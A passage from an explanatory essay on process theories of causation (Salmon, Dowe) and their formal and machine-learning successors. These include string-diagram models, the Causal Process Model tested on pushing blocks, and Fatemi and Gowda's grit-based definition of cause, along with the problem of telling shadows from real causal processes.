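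A more detailed diagram solves the problem. In it, the bottle is a wire that passes first through a box where Suzy's stone may hit it and then through a box where Billy's may. Intervening on Suzy's throw changes the state of the bottle between the two boxes, while intervening on Billy's changes nothing, because the bottle is already in pieces by the second box. Handfield and colleagues thought it arbitrary to distinguish earlier from later breakings just to get the right answer. The distinction seems less arbitrary here, since a process theorist has to draw the interactions in the order they happen anyway.

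### Copied causes and collisions

Salmon did not explain why the spoiled dinner screens off its effects from each other when the novice's shot at pool does not. Otsuka and colleagues explain the difference with a component called a *copier*, which has two output wires that both carry the same state as its input.

In the diagram for the dinner, the wire for the food goes into a copier, and each copy then goes through its own box to one of the students. If the food is bad, each student has a 0.8 chance of falling ill, whatever happens to the other. So both are ill with probability 0.64, only Smith with 0.16, only Jones with 0.16 and neither with 0.04. In general, if these four probabilities are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the cause screens off its effects if and only if

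*ad* = *bc*

for each state of the cause. Here both sides are 0.0256. Separate boxes after a copier always satisfy this condition, because we get each of the four numbers by multiplying one probability for Smith by one for Jones.

In the pool example, a single box takes the cue ball as input and outputs both balls. Its four probabilities can take any values that add up to one. For the novice, both balls go in with probability 0.5 and neither does with probability 0.5, so *ad* is 0.25 while *bc* is zero.

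The copier represents the fact that serving Smith does not make Jones's portion any less poisonous. A copier need not represent anything that makes copies, and here the cook divides the food among the plates without duplicating it. We could not use a copier to model calories, because a bigger helping for Smith leaves less for Jones.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that string diagrams can represent more than Bayesian networks can, though they leave a detailed comparison for later. They rely on Jacobs and colleagues, who showed that Bayesian networks correspond exactly to diagrams made of copiers and boxes with a single output. A collision has two outputs, so it has no counterpart among these boxes.

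This is right if we have to keep the same variables. But we can turn the pool example into a Bayesian network by adding a variable for the joint motion of the two balls just after they collide, which Salmon thought artificial. The same method works for any box with two outputs. Lorenz and Tull describe another method, which represents each hidden common cause by an extra variable with no causes of its own. For the novice, this might be the exact angle of the cue. So a collision box gives a more natural picture with fewer variables, but a Bayesian network with an added variable can produce every pattern of probabilities that the box allows.

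The copier also may not explain much, because we can use one only if the cause acts independently on each of its effects, which is very nearly what we wanted to explain. In the pool example, the diagram allows the balls to be correlated but omits the reason they are, which is that momentum is conserved. Still, the diagrams locate the difference where Salmon thought it was, in whether one interaction produces both effects or a separate interaction produces each. Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *The process theory of causality*, had already used this approach to ask when common causes should screen off their effects from each other. The 2025 paper leaves open what entitles us to use a copier in everyday cases. Part of the answer is known in quantum physics, where no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

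### When a changing thing is one process

In string diagrams, a wire is usually an *identity*, an operation that changes nothing. That suits a photon in empty space, but a baseball slows down and warms up as it flies. Salmon and Dowe had the same difficulty with the bullet, and Otsuka and colleagues propose to solve it by making explicit what a model ignores.

They start with a detailed description in which the ball does change. The functor then translates this description into the values we have chosen to record. A change is a *quasi-identity* if the functor turns it into an identity, leaving the recorded values the same. Suppose a ball slows from 40 to 39 metres a second. If we record only whether the ball is moving, the change is a quasi-identity and the flight is a single process. If we record speed to the nearest metre a second, the same change counts as an interaction with the air.

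Interactions depend on the model in a similar way. A box with two processes going in and two coming out represents an interaction only if we cannot split its matrix into two, one for each process. Two people talking in a room can treat the sound waves of their voices as independent, but an engineer designing a concert hall may not be able to. Salmon's 1984 principle required both processes to change. Otsuka and colleagues require only that one process make a difference to the other, so a catalyst can interact with the chemicals around it without changing.

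On this account, an event is a strict identity, the state of something at an instant. Joining identities together only gives another identity, so no series of instants adds up to a change. Otsuka and colleagues take this to explain why processes have to come first. This states the view neatly, but someone who thinks events are basic would not accept that they are identities.

Quasi-identities make precise Salmon's remark that whether a bullet is one process or many depends on the question we ask. They don't help with the dispute between Salmon and Dowe over shadows, because a shadow's movement along the ground is also a quasi-identity if the model records only whether the shadow is present. The movement of the lit strip along the wall is one too, if the model records only that the strip is lit.

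### Which wires are processes?

Otsuka and colleagues leave that dispute open. They say their formalism is neutral about what causal processes are, which they regard as a matter for empirical investigation. They point out that people can likewise build Bayesian networks without first deciding what can be a variable.

They also argue that their wires meet Salmon's original criterion, because a wire leaves every state as it was and so transmits any mark we put on it. But this is true of any wire, whatever it represents. If we draw a wire for the spot of light that travels round the wall, the model implies that a red filter held at one place on the wall will keep the spot red all the way round, which is false. So the empirical investigation that the formalism requires includes Salmon's filter test.

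The same four authors have since tried to supply a criterion. *因果の一般プロセス理論* ("General Process Theory of Causation"), a talk given in Japan in June 2026 (Saigo, Yoshii and colleagues 2026), begins with all the processes that could occur in a given setting. Roughly, an earlier stage is a cause of a later one if no possible process reaches the later stage, under the stated conditions, without going through the earlier one. Light that arrives at the wall after travelling the full distance from the lamp must have passed through the region near the lamp. But a spot can appear on the right of the wall without having been on the left, because somebody may have blocked the light there. They argue that this agrees with Salmon's criterion, because if a pulse cannot be white at the wall without having been white near the lamp, then a pulse that is red near the lamp will be red at the wall.

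The result depends on what we count as possible. If nobody could block the light on the left, every spot on the right would have been on the left first, and the spot would pass the test. So the theory relies on what could have happened, as Salmon's did before he gave up the mark criterion.

Saigo and colleagues argue that structural causal models also need this extra information. Suppose Billy throws a stone only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, and a window breaks. Now suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The same equations describe both stories. Suzy's throw corresponds to the boulder's fall, the flight of her stone to the ducking, Billy's throw to the boulder staying away, and the broken window to the hiker's survival. Yet Suzy's throw caused the window to break, while nobody would say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

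On their account, the stories differ in which possibilities are serious. It was possible that neither child would throw, and then the window would have stayed intact. The boulder would make a comparable difference only if it could come close to the hiker without having fallen, which it cannot. This seems an advance on the equations alone, though Saigo and colleagues have to decide for each story which possibilities are serious.

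Other parts of the older methods have carried over to string diagrams more easily. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of rules for working out the results of interventions from other probabilities. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) develops a general version of it for string diagrams. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also treats a causal model as a functor, and uses this to relate detailed models to coarser ones.

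It is less clear whether string diagrams can be learned from data. Many methods infer the arrows of a Bayesian network from observed probabilities, largely by checking which variables become independent once the values of others are known. Otsuka and colleagues leave open how far these methods will transfer to string diagrams. Collisions are an obvious difficulty. From a record of the novice's shots and of which balls went in, a program could infer that the shot does not screen off one ball from the other. But a hidden common cause, such as the angle of the cue, could produce the same statistics. To tell that the balls had collided, the program would need data on where they were and when.

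## Process ideas in machine learning: what has been built and what it leaves out

A program that learns from video has data of this kind, because each frame records where things were at one moment. Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing attention as a reinforcement learning problem for causal discovery*, want such programs to use the process theorists' picture of causation. They complain that the philosophers never supplied a formalism that a learning system could implement. Structural causal models are precise enough, but they normally use one fixed graph, whereas physical objects interact briefly and then stop.

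Dowe defines causal processes in terms of objects that have conserved quantities, but each frame of a video is only a grid of coloured dots, with no list of objects or record of their momentum. A program therefore needs a *state representation*, which turns each frame into numbers that describe the things in it, and a test for interactions that it can compute from those numbers. It also needs a training signal, which is a measure of error that it can reduce by adjusting itself. This error can't be measured against labels, because nobody will label millions of frames with the correct causal processes. Orujlu and colleagues instead have the program predict the next state and compare its prediction with what happened.

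### Objects, forces and controllers

Their system, the *Causal Process Model*, describes a scene with two kinds of node. An object node holds a list of numbers for one thing, such as a ball. A force node holds a list of numbers for an influence, such as a collision or a push from outside. At each moment, one *controller* picks the pairs of objects that are interacting and links each pair to a force. A second controller decides whether the force affects one object of the pair or both. Two neural networks then calculate the new states:

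new force = F(old force, the objects linked to it)

new object = O(old object, the forces linked to it).

The model uses the same network, F, for all forces and the same network, O, for all objects, so whatever it learns from one collision applies to the next. In the philosophers' terms, the successive states of an object make up a process, and a force node represents a causal interaction.

The links in a Causal Process Model replace *attention*, the operation that connects the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In attention, each part takes a weighted average of the others, and the weights always add up to one, so each part always takes input from at least one other. In a Causal Process Model, by contrast, a ball that rolls alone has no links.

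Suppose three equal balls lie in a line, and ball 1 rolls towards ball 2 at 2 metres a second.

| Moment | What happens | Links | Speeds afterwards (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ball 1 rolls alone | None | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Ball 1 hits ball 2 | Balls 1 and 2, through a force | 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | Ball 2 rolls alone | None | 0, 2, 0 |
| 4 | Ball 2 hits ball 3 | Balls 2 and 3, through a force | 0, 0, 2 |

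The model links two pairs in all. Linking every pair at every moment would require twelve links, and with ten balls it would require 45 at each moment.

Suppose somebody lifts ball 1 just before it reaches ball 2. In a structural causal model, we would delete the arrows into ball 1. The arrows from ball 1 towards ball 2 would remain, so the graph would still show a collision. We could write the equations so that these arrows do nothing unless the balls touch, but then we would need arrows between every pair of balls that might meet. Orujlu and colleagues accept that this could work but object to the density of the graph. Instead, they rerun the controllers from the moment of the intervention. Ball 1 is now linked to the force from the hand, and balls 2 and 3 never move.

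### Relevant features and three stages of training

Each object's list of numbers has eight parts, one for each combination of yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the part can change over time (*mutability*), whether it affects other things (*causal relevance*), and whether the controllers use it to choose links (*control relevance*). In a collision, velocity is mutable and causally relevant, mass is causally relevant but does not change, and colour usually has no effect. A force has only seven parts, because nothing about a force gets a "no" to all three questions.

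The designers fix how the networks treat each part, for example by having them copy the immutable parts unchanged from one moment to the next. Training then determines which features end up in which part. This is a serious attempt at a problem that Salmon's network of processes could not solve, that of separating the cue ball's speed from its blue spot.

Training has three stages, because the controllers need good representations to choose links, and the representations depend on which links they choose.

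1. *Prediction.* With the controllers fixed, the program adjusts the networks that read images and update states, so that its predictions come closer to the actual next state. It also pushes the states of unrelated frames apart. Otherwise it could make perfect predictions by giving every frame the same state.
2. *Expectation.* The program learns how much reward to give for each link. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds the choices that earn them, but this stage uses *inverse* reinforcement learning, which works back from choices to rewards. The aim is to find rewards that favour the links that make predictions most accurate.
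3. *Maximisation.* With the rewards fixed, the controllers learn to choose links that earn more. Each link costs 0.1, which discourages unnecessary ones.

The program then alternates between the second and third stages.

### Pushing blocks

Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues published a revised version of *Causal Process Models* at a conference in April 2026. They tested the model in a simulated world of coloured blocks that Nan Rosemary Ke and others designed in 2021. The only force is pushing, and a block can push only lighter blocks. The intensity of a block's colour shows its weight in the "observed" setting, but colour doesn't reliably indicate weight in the "unobserved" setting.

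The Causal Process Model was trained to predict one step ahead and tested at one, five and ten steps. A prediction counted as a hit if it was closer to the correct state than to any other state in a reference set. The ten other systems tested included a transformer, several graph neural networks and two systems designed to learn causal structure. In results averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds, the Causal Process Model did better than the others in most comparisons, and its lead grew with the number of steps. It was also generally more useful to a program that had to plan how to move a block to a target. The main results appear as graphs, without a table of scores.

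The paper gives figures for the effect of removing one component of the model. These come from the observed setting with three blocks and two training runs.

| Change to the model | Hits, 1 step (percentage points) | Hits, 5 steps | Hits, 10 steps | Planning reward, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rewards | −0.27 | −3.97 | −10.63 | −0.74 |
| Links chosen at random | −0.17 | −3.52 | −8.45 | −0.24 |
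| No division into eight parts | −0.19 | −4.12 | −13.01 | −1.08 |

All three components improve long predictions, and the division into parts helps most. Choosing links at random hurt the predictions least, which is surprising because the model's main idea is to choose them well. But with three blocks there are only three pairs, so a random choice is often right.

Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues also compared the model's links with the actual pushes. The model found 40 per cent of the pushes. Of the links it drew at moments when some block was pushing another, 54 per cent were correct, but over all moments only 8.4 per cent were. These figures imply that for every 100 real pushes, the model draws about 480 links. About 40 are correct, 34 are wrong links drawn while a push is happening somewhere, and about 400 are drawn when no block is pushing another.

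According to the 2025 abstract, the model can "uniquely recover graphs of dynamic causal processes". The later figures do not support a claim that strong. The model predicts well, but more than nine in ten of its links do not correspond to causal interactions. It does better on direction, since 74 per cent of all its links run from the heavier block to the lighter one, as real pushes do.

Another test examined where the model stores a block's position. A simple calculation could recover position almost perfectly from any of the four mutable parts, but hardly at all from the immutable ones. This is the right result, though the design makes it likely, because copying a position unchanged would spoil the prediction whenever a block moved. The test doesn't support the division by causal relevance, because position was just as easy to recover from the mutable parts labelled irrelevant as from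 those labelled relevant.

Orujlu and colleagues note that they tested their model in only one simulated world, with clearly visible objects, one kind of force and interactions between two objects at a time. They think they could extend the model to larger groups by linking a force to more than two objects.

### Grit and reachability

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (Fatemi and Gowda, 2024) had already connected process theories to reinforcement learning in a different way. Its method starts with an effect, such as losing a point in a video game, and looks for the earlier events that caused it. The method needs no causal graph or interventions. It uses Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) had described the study of causation in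 such models as "largely open".

They define an event as a change in one or more variables over a short time. The *grit* of a future event B is the lowest probability of B that anyone could achieve by choosing the best actions to avoid it. Its *reachability* is the highest probability anyone could achieve by trying to bring it about. An event A is a cause of B if and only if

1. A finishes before B begins, or just as it begins;
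2. A raises the expected grit of B, which then stays above its earlier level until B happens; and
3. the variables that change in A contribute positively to this rise, and contribute more than the other variables take away.

Suppose a marble is rolling on a shelf. From the middle of the shelf, it reaches the edge with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops safely. At the edge, it falls with probability 0.4 if somebody tries to catch it and 0.9 if nobody does. So at the edge, the grit of the fall is 0.4 and its reachability is 0.9. In the middle, both are half as large, at 0.2 and 0.45. If the marble reaches the edge and then falls, reaching the edge was a cause of the fall because it raised the grit from 0.2 to 0.4.

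Fatemi and Gowda prove two lemmas that let a program calculate grit and reachability. By the *value lemma*, grit is the best expected score, with its sign reversed, in a game where the player loses one point if B happens and nothing otherwise. At the edge, the best possible player tries to catch the marble and has an expected score of −0.4, so the grit is 0.4. Reachability is the best expected score in a game that awards a point for B. Finding the best expected score is a standard task in reinforcement learning.

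The *decomposition lemma* divides the change in grit among the variables. Each variable's share is roughly its change multiplied by the rate at which grit changes with it, plus terms for random fluctuations. Suppose a more detailed model also tracks the catcher's hand, which moves closer as the marble rolls to the edge. If the marble contributes +0.3 and the hand −0.1, grit rises by 0.2. The marble's roll passes the third condition because 0.3 is greater than 0.1.

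### Pong and insulin

Their first experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The program received four consecutive screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and learned the grit of losing a point. In one lost rally, the grit rose as the ball approached and fewer moves could save the point. The ball's movement between frames 50 and 51 brought the grit to one, after which the loss was certain. The method traced the rise to the pixels where the ball was moving.

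The player's failure to move the paddle cannot be a cause on Fatemi and Gowda's definition, because a paddle that stays still does not change. Dowe would also deny that it was a genuine cause, though most players would blame themselves for it.

The second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 13 variables, and the effect was a blood glucose level below 70 mg/dL. In one simulated day, the grit rose at minute 180 because of insulin under the skin, and glucose fell below 70 at minute 312. In another, the grit rose at minutes 180 and 510, but the first rise had disappeared before glucose fell too low, so the method identified only the second dose as a cause. These results are sensible, but the data came from a random schedule of meals and insulin. The program learned how likely low glucose was under that schedule, which equals the grit only if, as Fatemi and Gowda assume, the schedule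 was nearly the best way to avoid low glucose.

Their definition handles some cases that troubled the philosophers. The chalk on the cue ball adds nothing to the grit of the eight ball dropping, so it is not a cause. If Suzy throws her stone before Billy does, and nobody can stop it, the grit of the bottle breaking is already one when Billy throws, so his throw cannot raise it.

But suppose Billy throws first, with a slow, high lob, and Suzy's faster stone then breaks the bottle. Billy's throw brings the grit to one, and Fatemi and Gowda prove that it then stays there. So by their definition, Billy's throw causes the bottle to break and Suzy's does not. Dowe correctly identifies Suzy's throw as the cause by checking which stone touched the glass.

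Using the lowest probability creates another difficulty. Suppose a goalkeeper could certainly save a penalty but stands still. The kick leaves the grit of a goal at zero, because the keeper can still save it, so the kick does not count as a cause. The only cause is the last part of the ball's flight, after a save has become impossible. Fatemi and Gowda allow us to treat later actions as fixed, which would make the kick a cause again. Whether the kick is a cause then depends on whose actions we treat as fixed.

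*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) works in the other direction, starting with a causal graph and deriving a version of the Bellman recursion. Reinforcement learning programs use this rule to calculate the value of a state from the reward there and the value of what follows.

### The same words with other meanings

Several technical uses of the philosophers' vocabulary are unrelated to their distinction between causal processes and pseudo-processes. The "process" in a Markov decision process is any sequence of states that unfolds by chance, so the term could describe a shadow as well as a ball. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, uses "process" to mean a mapping from states to outcomes that runs after an agent has acted, as when a robot pushes a domino and waits for the rest to fall. David, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *The WHY in Business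 Processes*, use "causal process models" in business process management. Researchers who work with string diagrams call any system of wires and boxes a "process theory", whatever the boxes represent.

*Computational Mechanics* introduces "causal states" but deliberately requires only Hume's regular succession, stated in terms of probabilities. The spot a lighthouse beam casts on a wall would easily meet that requirement.

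### Would these programs reject a shadow?

A Causal Process Model calculates every object's next state from its last one, even if the object has no links. So if the network that processes the images identifies a ball's shadow as an object, the model will treat the shadow's earlier states as causes of its later ones, as Russell's account of causal lines implied. In reality, the ball and the light produce the shadow afresh at every moment. To represent this, the model would have to link the ball to the shadow in every frame. Since each link carries a penalty of 0.1, and a steadily moving shadow is easy to predict without one, training favours incorrectly leaving these links out.

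The model does no better with collisions. In Maher and Otte's example, two balls collide on a transparent table, and their shadows meet on the floor and change direction. The model could represent this correctly with two forces, one from each ball to its own shadow. But a single force between the shadows would be simpler and predict the change equally well.

The model might avoid the problem by treating a ball and its shadow as one object and storing the shadow among the irrelevant features. It could also learn better from videos in which a lamp under the table removes one shadow while the other still turns. But the design does not ensure that the model will group them this way or receive such videos. The block experiments do not test this, because they score only the pushes.

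Fatemi and Gowda consider events that are correlated only because they have a common cause. They argue that if A causes both A′ and B, and A′ has no influence on B, then A′ contributes nothing to the grit of B. This shows that their definition gives the right answer when we know how the system works, but not that a program would learn the right answer from data, because they assume from the start that A′ has no influence.

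Suppose the grit of the eight ball's dropping rises by 0.01 for every centimetre the ball moves towards the pocket. Under a fixed overhead lamp, the ball's shadow moves the same distance. A network will therefore fit the data equally well if it attributes 0.01 per centimetre to the ball, 0.01 to the shadow, or 0.005 to each. The decomposition lemma gives a different cause in each case.

Fatemi and Gowda define a system's state as the smallest set of numbers from which we can predict its future. Under this definition, we could leave out either the ball's position or the shadow's, because we can calculate each from the other equally easily.

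Bellot, Branson and van der Schaar (2021), in *Neural Graphical Modelling in Continuous-Time*, use a test that can sometimes break this tie. Under this test, one variable influences another only if its past improves our predictions of the other when we already know the past of everything else. They assume that each variable has small random disturbances of its own. If the shadow wobbles slightly because the lamp shakes, the shadow is a less accurate guide to the ball's future than the ball is, and adds nothing once we know where the ball has been.

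Bellot and colleagues prove that, given enough data and under certain assumptions, their method finds the correct graph. One assumption is that the data include every relevant variable, and they note that otherwise several graphs may fit the data. For example, if a camera films only the floor, the colliding shadows will appear to influence each other. The test also covers only how different variables affect one another. The process theorists' first question was whether a single thing's earlier stages produce its later ones, which none of these three methods addresses.

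### Learning what is conserved

Dowe would expect conserved quantities to answer that question, but neither the Causal Process Model nor Fatemi and Gowda's method uses them. The Causal Process Model does not require one ball to gain the momentum that another loses, and its second controller may apply a force to only one of the two. The contributions in Fatemi and Gowda's method add up to the total change in grit, but grit is a probability, which can rise or fall without a matching change elsewhere.

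A program could instead search recorded motion for quantities whose total stays constant, but this would not by itself exclude shadows. In the earlier collision, a 0.17 kg ball bounces back off a stationary ball of twice its mass. Under an overhead light, the shadows have the same velocities as the balls. A program given only the shadows' positions over time could assign one a "mass" of 0.17 and the other 0.34, and would find that their total "momentum" was conserved too. Dowe says that shadows do not possess momentum, but the program could not detect this from their positions, which fit the conservation law.

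More varied videos would show the difference between balls and shadows. If a ball bounces off a block of very clear glass, which casts almost no shadow, the block gains the momentum the ball loses. The "momentum" of the ball's shadow changes by the same amount, but no other shadow gains what it loses. A ball that hits a marble also sets it rolling, while a shadow can sweep across the marble without moving it. A program trained on enough cases like these could learn that the law for balls holds generally and the law for shadows does not. It would then have a reason to prefer the balls without being told which things are objects.
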